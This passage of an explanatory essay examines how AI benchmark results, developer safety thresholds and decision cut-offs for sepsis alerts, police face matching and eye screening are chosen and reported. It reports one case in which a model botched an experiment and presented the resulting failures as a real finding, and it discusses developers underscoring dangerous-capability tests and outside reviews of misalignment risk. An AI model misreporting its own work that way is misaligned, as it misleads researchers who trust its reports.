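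This is the best-of-ten problem on a larger scale. If all 27 versions had been equally good and luck typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average. The versions will have differed in quality, though, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. A developer with several candidates also has a good reason to ask users which they prefer, and users benefit if the developer releases the winner.

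Readers then compare the best of 27 versions with a rival's only attempt. Collecting new votes on the released version would remove most of the luck from its score.

Singh and colleagues describe another advantage that fresh votes wouldn't remove, which is access to the leaderboard's data. They estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. A developer can use this data to train its models on the kinds of questions that Arena users ask. Even limited extra data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test set made from similar questions, by up to 112%, enough to turn a score of 20% into about 42%. The researchers conclude that models improve more on this leaderboard than they do in general.

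The 112% is an upper figure for the gain the data can produce, not a measure of how much any company gained. The number of private versions also doesn't show how far Meta's published score rose. The study does establish that some developers could select results when their rivals couldn't, and that readers didn't know this.

### One model with scores of 63% and 99.9%

A developer can also choose between test set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive puzzles to measure how well a model reasons about unfamiliar problems. A program called a harness presents each puzzle to the model and carries out the model's moves. According to EconoTimes (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and 99.9% with a provider adapter. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* describes the adapter as custom. OpenAI's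 announcement highlighted the 99.9% score.

Both results are genuine, and the benchmark's operator recorded them. A customer that builds similar software around the model may get close to the higher score. But a customer that uses the model without an adapter could reasonably feel misled, because the model falls 37.3 points short of a perfect score without one and 0.1 points short with one.

EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of paid work that OpenAI created. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had a disappointing result or didn't run the test.

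Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. On its launch page, OpenAI compares GPT-6 Astra with its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. The new model scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, and the old one scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A buyer choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic learns little from this comparison. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gives an innocent explanation: neither company could test against the other's new model because it wasn't available yet. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis ran both models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first on its two main indices, although OpenAI's charts showed GPT-6 Astra ahead almost everywhere else.

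Even a neutral tester's ranking depends on which benchmarks it includes. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall index, with separate versions for particular subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. OpenAI, which makes GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.1, could therefore each truthfully advertise a lead by choosing which index to cite.

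The overall gap is also too small to mean much. In the 23 October issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166. They also report that Epoch, in its latest checks of benchmarks made by others, verified one, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge another four. A developer can therefore report every result honestly and still mislead buyers if the benchmark is unsound.

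### When a user grades the models on its own work

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by testing models on its own tasks. Epoch did this with 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded each result against a list of what they would expect from an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

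In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first place with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because every result would have needed revision or a fresh attempt. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the models' limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who trusted that report would have drawn a false conclusion, no matter how many other items on the list GPT-6 Astra had satisfied.

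Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index. If there were again 11 tasks, the gap would total 187 points across them, so no single task, scored out of 100, could explain it.

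| | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index (GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1) | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering index (same models) | 164 | 167 |
| Epoch's own work, October (same models) | 65% | 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November (GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2) | 65% | 82% |

Epoch compiles the index, so this mismatch isn't evidence that OpenAI chose a flattering test. Hong and colleagues give more general reasons why benchmark results can differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement.

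Epoch's results support the view that deployers should set the threshold. Epoch knows what it needs from a chart or an article, and its own staff would have to correct the mistakes. But its choices also affected the scores. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If 11 equally weighted tasks average 65%, adding a twelfth with full marks raises the average to 68%. Removing the task made sense for a test of what models still can't do, but it also made the models look slightly worse. The staff who graded the work may also have had some interest in finding that AI couldn't replace them.

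Whether an analysis passes also depends on whose work it has to match. In November, two of Anthropic's models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor, but not as well as it would expect from an employee. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution when a developer uses its own model as a grader.

Few buyers will go to this much trouble. A company that wants a chatbot to answer routine emails may reasonably decide that a week of grading would cost more than picking the wrong model. It will then have to rely on published scores.

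### Developers that judge their own safety thresholds

For the most capable models, developers publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, and some add separate risk reports. These documents also cover whether a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI used to judge whether the model had reached "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and AI self-improvement. OpenAI itself defines these levels and decides whether its models have reached them.

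Developers want a model to look capable when they advertise it, but they have an incentive to get low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can lead to expensive safeguards or a delayed release. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the test set-up can matter. A developer that tested for dangerous abilities with a basic harness might place its model below a threshold that the same model would cross with a better harness. Those two scores are not evidence that any developer has done this, but an outside reviewer should check how hard the developer tried to get a high score.

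Anthropic's risk reports have had more outside review than most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains the company's own assessment of the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. It also lists changes to two of the company's thresholds, one for AI that automates AI research and another for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent reviewer.

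Some of the content is unfavourable to Anthropic. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article also describes the company's disclosure that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. A company interested only in its image would probably have left that disclosure out.

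METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and published an updated review reflecting the planned changes. As in the FDA's review of radiology software, the developer improved its case after an outside reviewer found it inadequate.

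In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered the report's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it will need to be reassessed for each more capable model.

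Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions. Such a veto is still a problem because readers cannot see any reviews a company blocked. Anthropic seems to have used its power lightly in this case, since METR could publish such a critical review.

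METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, and thought the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In an assessment METR published alongside the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers can check only part of the reasoning.

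Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore didn't concede in the filing that the July models had crossed a threshold. The two organisations could disagree about much of the same evidence, partly because how much AI speeds up research is harder to measure than how many cancers a program misses. Applying a threshold this open to interpretation gives a party nearly as much power as setting it.

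A developer can also change its own rules. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an October exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended changes to the company's safety policy to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei said the company needed flexibility. A policy written before anyone knew what the models could do may well need revising. But the company that decides the old rule was too strict is also the one that wants to continue, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a revision is sensible or just convenient for the company.

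### A US rule that requires model cards

Most of this reporting is voluntary, but one US regulator has made a form of model card compulsory. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. If a certified product comes with a predictive tool, such as one that warns of a patient's risk of sepsis, the developer must supply detailed information about that tool. The rule took effect in March 2024, and developers had to comply from 31 December that year, according to JD Supra's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework*. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the agency calls these its "AI model card" requirements. They are disclosure requirements, so a hospital still has to decide whether the tool is accurate enough.

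ONC now wants to "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The change is part of a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven, including the one that requires model cards. ONC's general aim is to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. On model cards in particular, it cites a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

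The point about usefulness has some merit, because a busy doctor is unlikely to read about a tool's test data before responding to its warning. But the requirement had applied for only about a year when the agency proposed removing it, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time, so there had been little time to measure any benefit. The staff who choose a hospital's software are also more likely than bedside doctors to read the cards, and could use them to reject a tool tested on patients very unlike their own. A study of only how doctors used the cards would miss this benefit.

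The repeal was still a proposal in August, when The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) criticised the government for preparing to weaken oversight while two-thirds of clinicians were using AI. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows the change would apply as soon as a final rule took effect. Hospitals could still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group could probably insist on it, but a small rural hospital might have to accept whatever the developer chose to provide.

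## When deployers move the cut-off themselves

A hospital that gets full test results from a developer still has to choose a decision cut-off. Deployers' handling of this choice is unusually well documented in two cases: US hospitals that use software to warn staff of sepsis, and UK police forces that use software to search custody photographs for suspects' faces. These organisations could see how much work a cut-off made for their staff, but much of the harm from errors fell on other people.

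### Sepsis alerts at one hospital

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient is developing it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health record software, includes a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The hospital decides which score triggers an alert.

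In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and other University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's documents and other data it had reported gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The hospital had set its cut-off at 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes. The results at that cut-off were:

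| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the sepsis patients it caught had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not, so the model raised about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

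Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said a cut-off this low would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and a higher one would suit ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more than 67% of cases. The choice of cut-off also can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off.

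### How the definition and timing change the score

Much of the gap came from what each side counted as predicting sepsis. Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. His team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered its definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

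Timing matters because a patient's record changes once a doctor suspects sepsis. If the doctor orders antibiotics and the model uses that order as a warning sign, the model can score well without giving the doctor any new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received treatment or tests.

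Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and outside tests have broadly confirmed Epic's accuracy figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

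The results still depend on which patients are counted. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, this removed 30% of sepsis cases. A cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one set of predictions from the new version against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Under the research definition, the AUC fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first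 ordered a lactate test, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

A tester can also count whole hospital stays or individual scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did both for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They first took the highest score from each stay, or from the last eight hours before sepsis began if the patient developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. They then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed a high recent score within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. The hourly check is closer to what nurses experience, because they have to respond to an alert without knowing what will happen later in the stay.

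### Alert fatigue and local cut-offs

Staff who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore them, so a hospital can have a good reason to raise its cut-off. Suppose a low cut-off flags 80 of every 100 cases and staff act on 50% of those alerts, while a higher one flags 60 and staff act on 80% of those alerts. Staff would treat 48 patients with the higher cut-off, compared with 40 with the lower one.

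Catching a few more cases can also require a lot of extra work. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* tested a different system in an emergency department. At the cut-off in use, the system caught 76.4% of cases and typically raised about 10 false alerts a day. A lower cut-off would have caught 80.1% and raised about 12. Because severe sepsis was rare, the lower cut-off would have added roughly 80 false alerts for each extra case caught.

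The number of alerts can rise sharply even if nobody changes the cut-off. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) applied a cut-off of 6 to scores from the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many, which stopped any useful alerts along with the false ones. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off.

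Hospitals can instead mute further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues recommend this in their four-system study, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. After an early false alert, the mute can block a correct one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. The hospitals in Tuttle's study used a version of the model that had not been adjusted to local patients, so muting may do less harm elsewhere.

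The four-system study also provides good evidence that hospitals need different cut-offs. The researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of cases in each system:

| Health system | Score needed | Patients without sepsis who were flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
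| Emory | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Epic recommends starting with a cut-off of 25, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at Emory. The scores may differ so much partly because each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients. A regulator that fixed a single score would therefore set a different standard in each system. It could instead require a minimum sensitivity and let each hospital find the score that achieves it.

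A hospital can find that score only by testing the model on its own patients, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without doing so.

### The police cut-off that lasted a month

UK police use the Police National Database to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. The *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing, describes about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. The software scores how similar each photograph is to the image, and a cut-off can exclude those with low scores. A trained operator and an investigating officer then review the possible matches. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead that needs further evidence.

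The Home Office commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports searches for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photographs. Some searches were for people with a photograph in the database, and others were for people without one, so any match was false. The table shows how often the software found the right person in the first kind of search and how often it returned a false match in the second.

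| Cut-off | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the cut-off greatly reduced false matches for every group, although the ratio between groups could still grow. At 0.70, a search for a Black woman was about five times as likely to return a false match as a search for a white woman (71.6% against 14.9%). At 0.80, it was almost 100 times as likely (9.9% against 0.1%). The lower cut-off produced seven times as many false matches for Black women, even though it looks fairer if judged by the ratio alone. The 0.90 setting removed false matches but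 made the software less likely to find Black people who were in the database. It found 87% of them, compared with 91% of white people and 98% of Asian people.

Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs' representative body, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), ordered a higher cut-off that significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer "investigative leads", and the police reversed the change the following month.

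According to NPCC documents, the higher cut-off reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The documents also record complaints that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. This is a serious objection to the higher cut-off, because a missed match can leave an offender free to harm someone else, while a low cut-off mostly just takes up some of officers' time if they reliably reject false matches.

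A possible match counts as a lead whether it is right or wrong, so the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't measure how many offenders the police would have missed. In the NPL's test, even the 0.90 cut-off lost only about 8% of correct matches, while the police lost three quarters of their possible matches, so many of those may have been false. Poor images could also explain part of the difference, since the volunteers' photographs were generally good and the police often search with worse ones. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* gives another reason for caution about counting leads, because it found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 searches, or 2%, across the national database and a separate one for child abuse images.

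The Home Office and NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which cut-off the police were using. The Home Office says the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Police do publish some cut-offs for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by. The government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* gives a cut-off of 0.64 for cameras at the port of Holyhead, though scores from different software aren't comparable.

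### What has happened since

The Home Office published the NPL's findings in December 2025. It said police had reissued their training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups. The ICO, the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It therefore had no chance to object when the police restored the lower cut-off.

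The case for a low cut-off depends heavily on officers checking the results, and inspectors have since found weaknesses in those checks. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the police inspectorate's November report. Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some didn't look for enough supporting evidence before acting. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and the police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

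The government announced an independent watchdog for police technology on 4 November, in Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Whose costs counted

Pressure from staff pushed the cut-off in opposite directions in the two cases. False sepsis alerts take up nurses' time, which gives hospitals a reason to raise the cut-off, but patients suffer when the software then misses more cases. The police had a reason to lower the cut-off because missed face matches deprive detectives of leads, but people with photographs in the database then risk being wrongly suspected. This fits the earlier argument that deployers give too little weight to harm to others.

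The evidence is stronger for the police. Their own documents record both the reduction in bias and the decision to give it up for operational effectiveness. Michigan may have helped patients by switching off its alerts, if nurses were too busy to use them. Hospitals also have reasons to care about missed cases, since US health agencies judge them partly on sepsis. There is no sign in either case that the people at risk from errors had a say in the cut-off.

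Besides moving the cut-off, deployers could have reduced errors by updating their software. Hospitals on Epic's first version could have switched to the second, which caught the same share of cases with fewer false alarms. The police were also using an old version of their software, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the supplier's newer versions have smaller differences between groups.

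Two cases can't show how often deployers neglect harm to other people, especially since both became known through researchers or journalists who found a problem. They also can't show which cut-off would have been best. To find out, the police could rerun a sample of past searches at both cut-offs, then count the offenders they would have missed and the innocent people they would have spared. Hospitals would need to compare deaths and delays in treatment at different cut-offs, which the four-system study was not designed to do.

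## What independent threshold-setting would require

An independent body that set acceptance thresholds would need seven things:

1. authority to fix the metric, the test set and the threshold before anyone sees the results
2. test data that providers can't see and that resemble the people the system will assess
3. enough cases to tell a good system from a bad one
4. funding that doesn't depend on how many systems pass
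5. a way of weighing harms that includes the people who would suffer them
6. monitoring once a system is in use
7. consequences for systems that fail

Two public testing programmes already meet several of these requirements. One compared commercial software for diabetic eye screening in London, and the other is the US government's long-running evaluation of face recognition.

### Fixing the rules before the results

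The NHS invites everyone aged 12 and over with diabetes to have their eyes photographed every one or two years. A trained grader checks the photographs for diabetic retinopathy, and up to two more graders look at those that show disease. Software could do the first check, so that graders would see only the photographs it flags.

In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues ran eight commercial programs on photographs from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. Disease is called "referable" when it is serious enough to need closer monitoring or hospital care.

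| Program | Referable disease caught | Flagged without referable disease | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

The researchers controlled the test but couldn't make companies take it. They invited 25 and gave them 15 months to submit software. The 17 that didn't take part included Google and the maker of IDx-DR. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results, though others may have had no plans to sell in England. A large buyer such as the NHS could make the test a condition of purchase. Thousands of employers buy hiring software separately, so a regulator would need a law to require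 a test there.

Nobody had set a binding pass mark for the software either. The screening programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. The number of programs that pass depends on how much of that standard applies:

| Rule | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| At least as good as the first human grader on the more severe stages | 8 |
| Sensitivity above 85% for referable disease | 6 |
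| The same, but also expecting software to flag photographs too poor to grade | 3 |
| Sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 80% | 1 |

Only Remidio meets both parts of the human standard. Yet the UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) picked out EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC, because only those three matched human graders' sensitivity for referable disease. There is good reason to relax the specificity rule, since it exists to spare hospitals unnecessary referrals and a false alarm from the software only takes up some of a human grader's time. But Remidio's maker could fairly object to a rule chosen after the results were known.

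Even with an independent test, someone still has to choose the threshold, and providers can describe the results as they like. NEC Software Solutions' *NEC Health's AI algorithm validated in landmark Lancet study* advertises the program with the highest sensitivity, which also flagged more than two-thirds of the patients without referable disease.

If one body runs the test and another makes the final decision, the deciding body should have to explain in writing any departure from the testing body's advice. This requirement would have helped when FHFA approved a credit score that its testers reportedly hadn't recommended.

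### Measurement without a pass mark

NIST, the US agency whose AI framework leaves risk tolerance to organisations, has tested face recognition software for more than two decades. Developers send in compiled software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives the software. These rules stop developers from running ten tests and publishing only the best result, at least within NIST's programme.

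NIST sets no pass mark, and developers must state under the agreement that the results aren't an endorsement. Because there are many categories and no threshold, most companies can find a result to advertise. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in August. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust's software rose from 289th to 178th in one category. A police force reading about either result would still have to decide how many false matches are acceptable.

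The agreement also lets developers submit software that isn't on sale, so a customer could buy a less accurate version than the one NIST tested. A body that grants approval would need to test the exact version on sale, at the cut-off customers will use. Six of the eight eye screening programs had a second approved cut-off, with lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms, so a statement that EyeArt passed would need to include the cut-off.

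### Data that providers can't see

In London, the clinical team removed patients' personal details and put the photographs in a secure computing environment. The companies' software processed them there, while the human grades stayed elsewhere. Nobody had used these photographs to train any of the programs. The photographs came from consecutive visits instead of a selection of clear cases. Of these visits, 39% were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients.

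Hiding the test data isn't enough if providers can submit software repeatedly. A developer that submits two slightly different versions learns which one does better on the hidden photographs, and can build the next version from it. After many rounds, the software is more accurate on the test set than on other photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain that NIST accepts one submission every four months partly to slow this down. NIST also supplies no training images and forbids software to contact a server. If NIST catches software trying, it stops all the organisation's tests and deletes its reports. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page last updated in 2025, still lists the four-month limit.

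Secrecy prevents providers from checking the answers that determine their scores. The London test treated the final human grade as correct. But second graders recheck only 10% of the photographs that the first grader considers free of retinopathy, so when a program detected disease that the first grader had missed, the test would often have counted it as a false alarm. An independent body would need an appeals procedure, such as a panel of specialists who re-examine a random sample of disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software.

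### How many cases are enough

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 80% sensitivity and a system's true sensitivity is 85%. The tester wants a system at exactly 80% to pass no more than 2.5% of the time, and the better system to pass 80% of the time. A standard approximation gives the number of real cases needed:

n = [1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / (0.85 − 0.80)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% error rate and the 80% chance of passing. The result is about 470 cases, and the system has to catch roughly 393 of them, or 83.6%. If the tester takes people as they come and 1% have the condition, finding 470 cases means testing 47,000 people. The smaller the system's margin over the threshold, the more cases the test needs:

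| True sensitivity | Cases needed to show it exceeds 80% | People needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 110 | 11,000 |
| 85% | 470 | 47,000 |
| 82.5% | 1,950 | 195,000 |

A prevalence of 1% is realistic, since proliferative retinopathy, the stage most likely to cause blindness, appeared in 1,978 of the 201,438 London visits with complete grades. Checking one ethnic group separately takes far more data. If the disease were equally common in every group, finding 470 cases among Black patients would take about 280,000 London visits. Rudnicka and colleagues set a different target and calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to meet it. They wanted the lower ends of the confidence intervals for this disease to differ by no more than one percentage point between the three main ethnic groups.

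A tester could save work by taking 470 known cases from an archive, since sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. But the archive would have to be representative, because every program would score well if most of the cases were advanced. All eight programs caught at least 95% of proliferative disease, but their sensitivity for the mildest referable kind ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%.

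Sharing one test set also spreads the cost. If eight companies each collected their own 200,000 visits, they would need 1.6 million in total, and buyers still couldn't compare the results directly.

### When a useless product is worth submitting

The 2.5% false-pass rate is only a convention. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, derive a rate from the provider's finances instead. In their model a regulator (the principal) can't see how good a product is, while the provider (the agent) can. The provider pays C to take the test and earns R if the product passes. If a useless product passes with probability a, its provider can expect to make

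a × R − C

This is negative whenever the false-pass rate, a, is less than C/R. A regulator that keeps a below C/R therefore makes bluffing unprofitable, so providers that know their products are useless should stay away.

In the paper's example, a company pays $10 million for a drug trial that a useless drug passes 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million. Suppose useless drugs then outnumber effective ones by 20 to 1, and effective drugs pass 80% of the time. Of the approved drugs, 56% would be useless, even though the test hasn't changed. If useless drugs passed only 0.5% of the time, with approval still worth $1 billion, the company would again lose $5 million on average.

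Testing software on stored photographs is much cheaper than a drug trial, so C is small and the rule becomes stricter. If a company spends £100,000 on preparing its software for a test and would earn £10 million from a pass, C/R is 1%. A useless product would then make £150,000 on average at a false-pass rate of 2.5%, but lose £50,000 at 0.5%. But reducing the false-pass rate to 0.5% raises the number of cases in the earlier calculation from 470 to about 710.

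The regulator could instead raise C by charging a fee. With a £200,000 fee, a company with a useless product would lose £50,000 on average even at a false-pass rate of 2.5%. But the fee might also keep out a small company with a good product. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) describes a related model in which the regulator pays part of the testing costs of applicants who aren't yet sure their product works. A subsidy attracts more of these applicants but weakens the deterrent, so a regulator would have to judge whether bluffing or a lack of applicants was the bigger problem.

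If a retest costs only £5,000 because the software is ready, C/R for that attempt is 0.05%, and trying again would be worthwhile under almost any normal test. The rule therefore works for retests only if each one costs enough or the provider has to wait between attempts.

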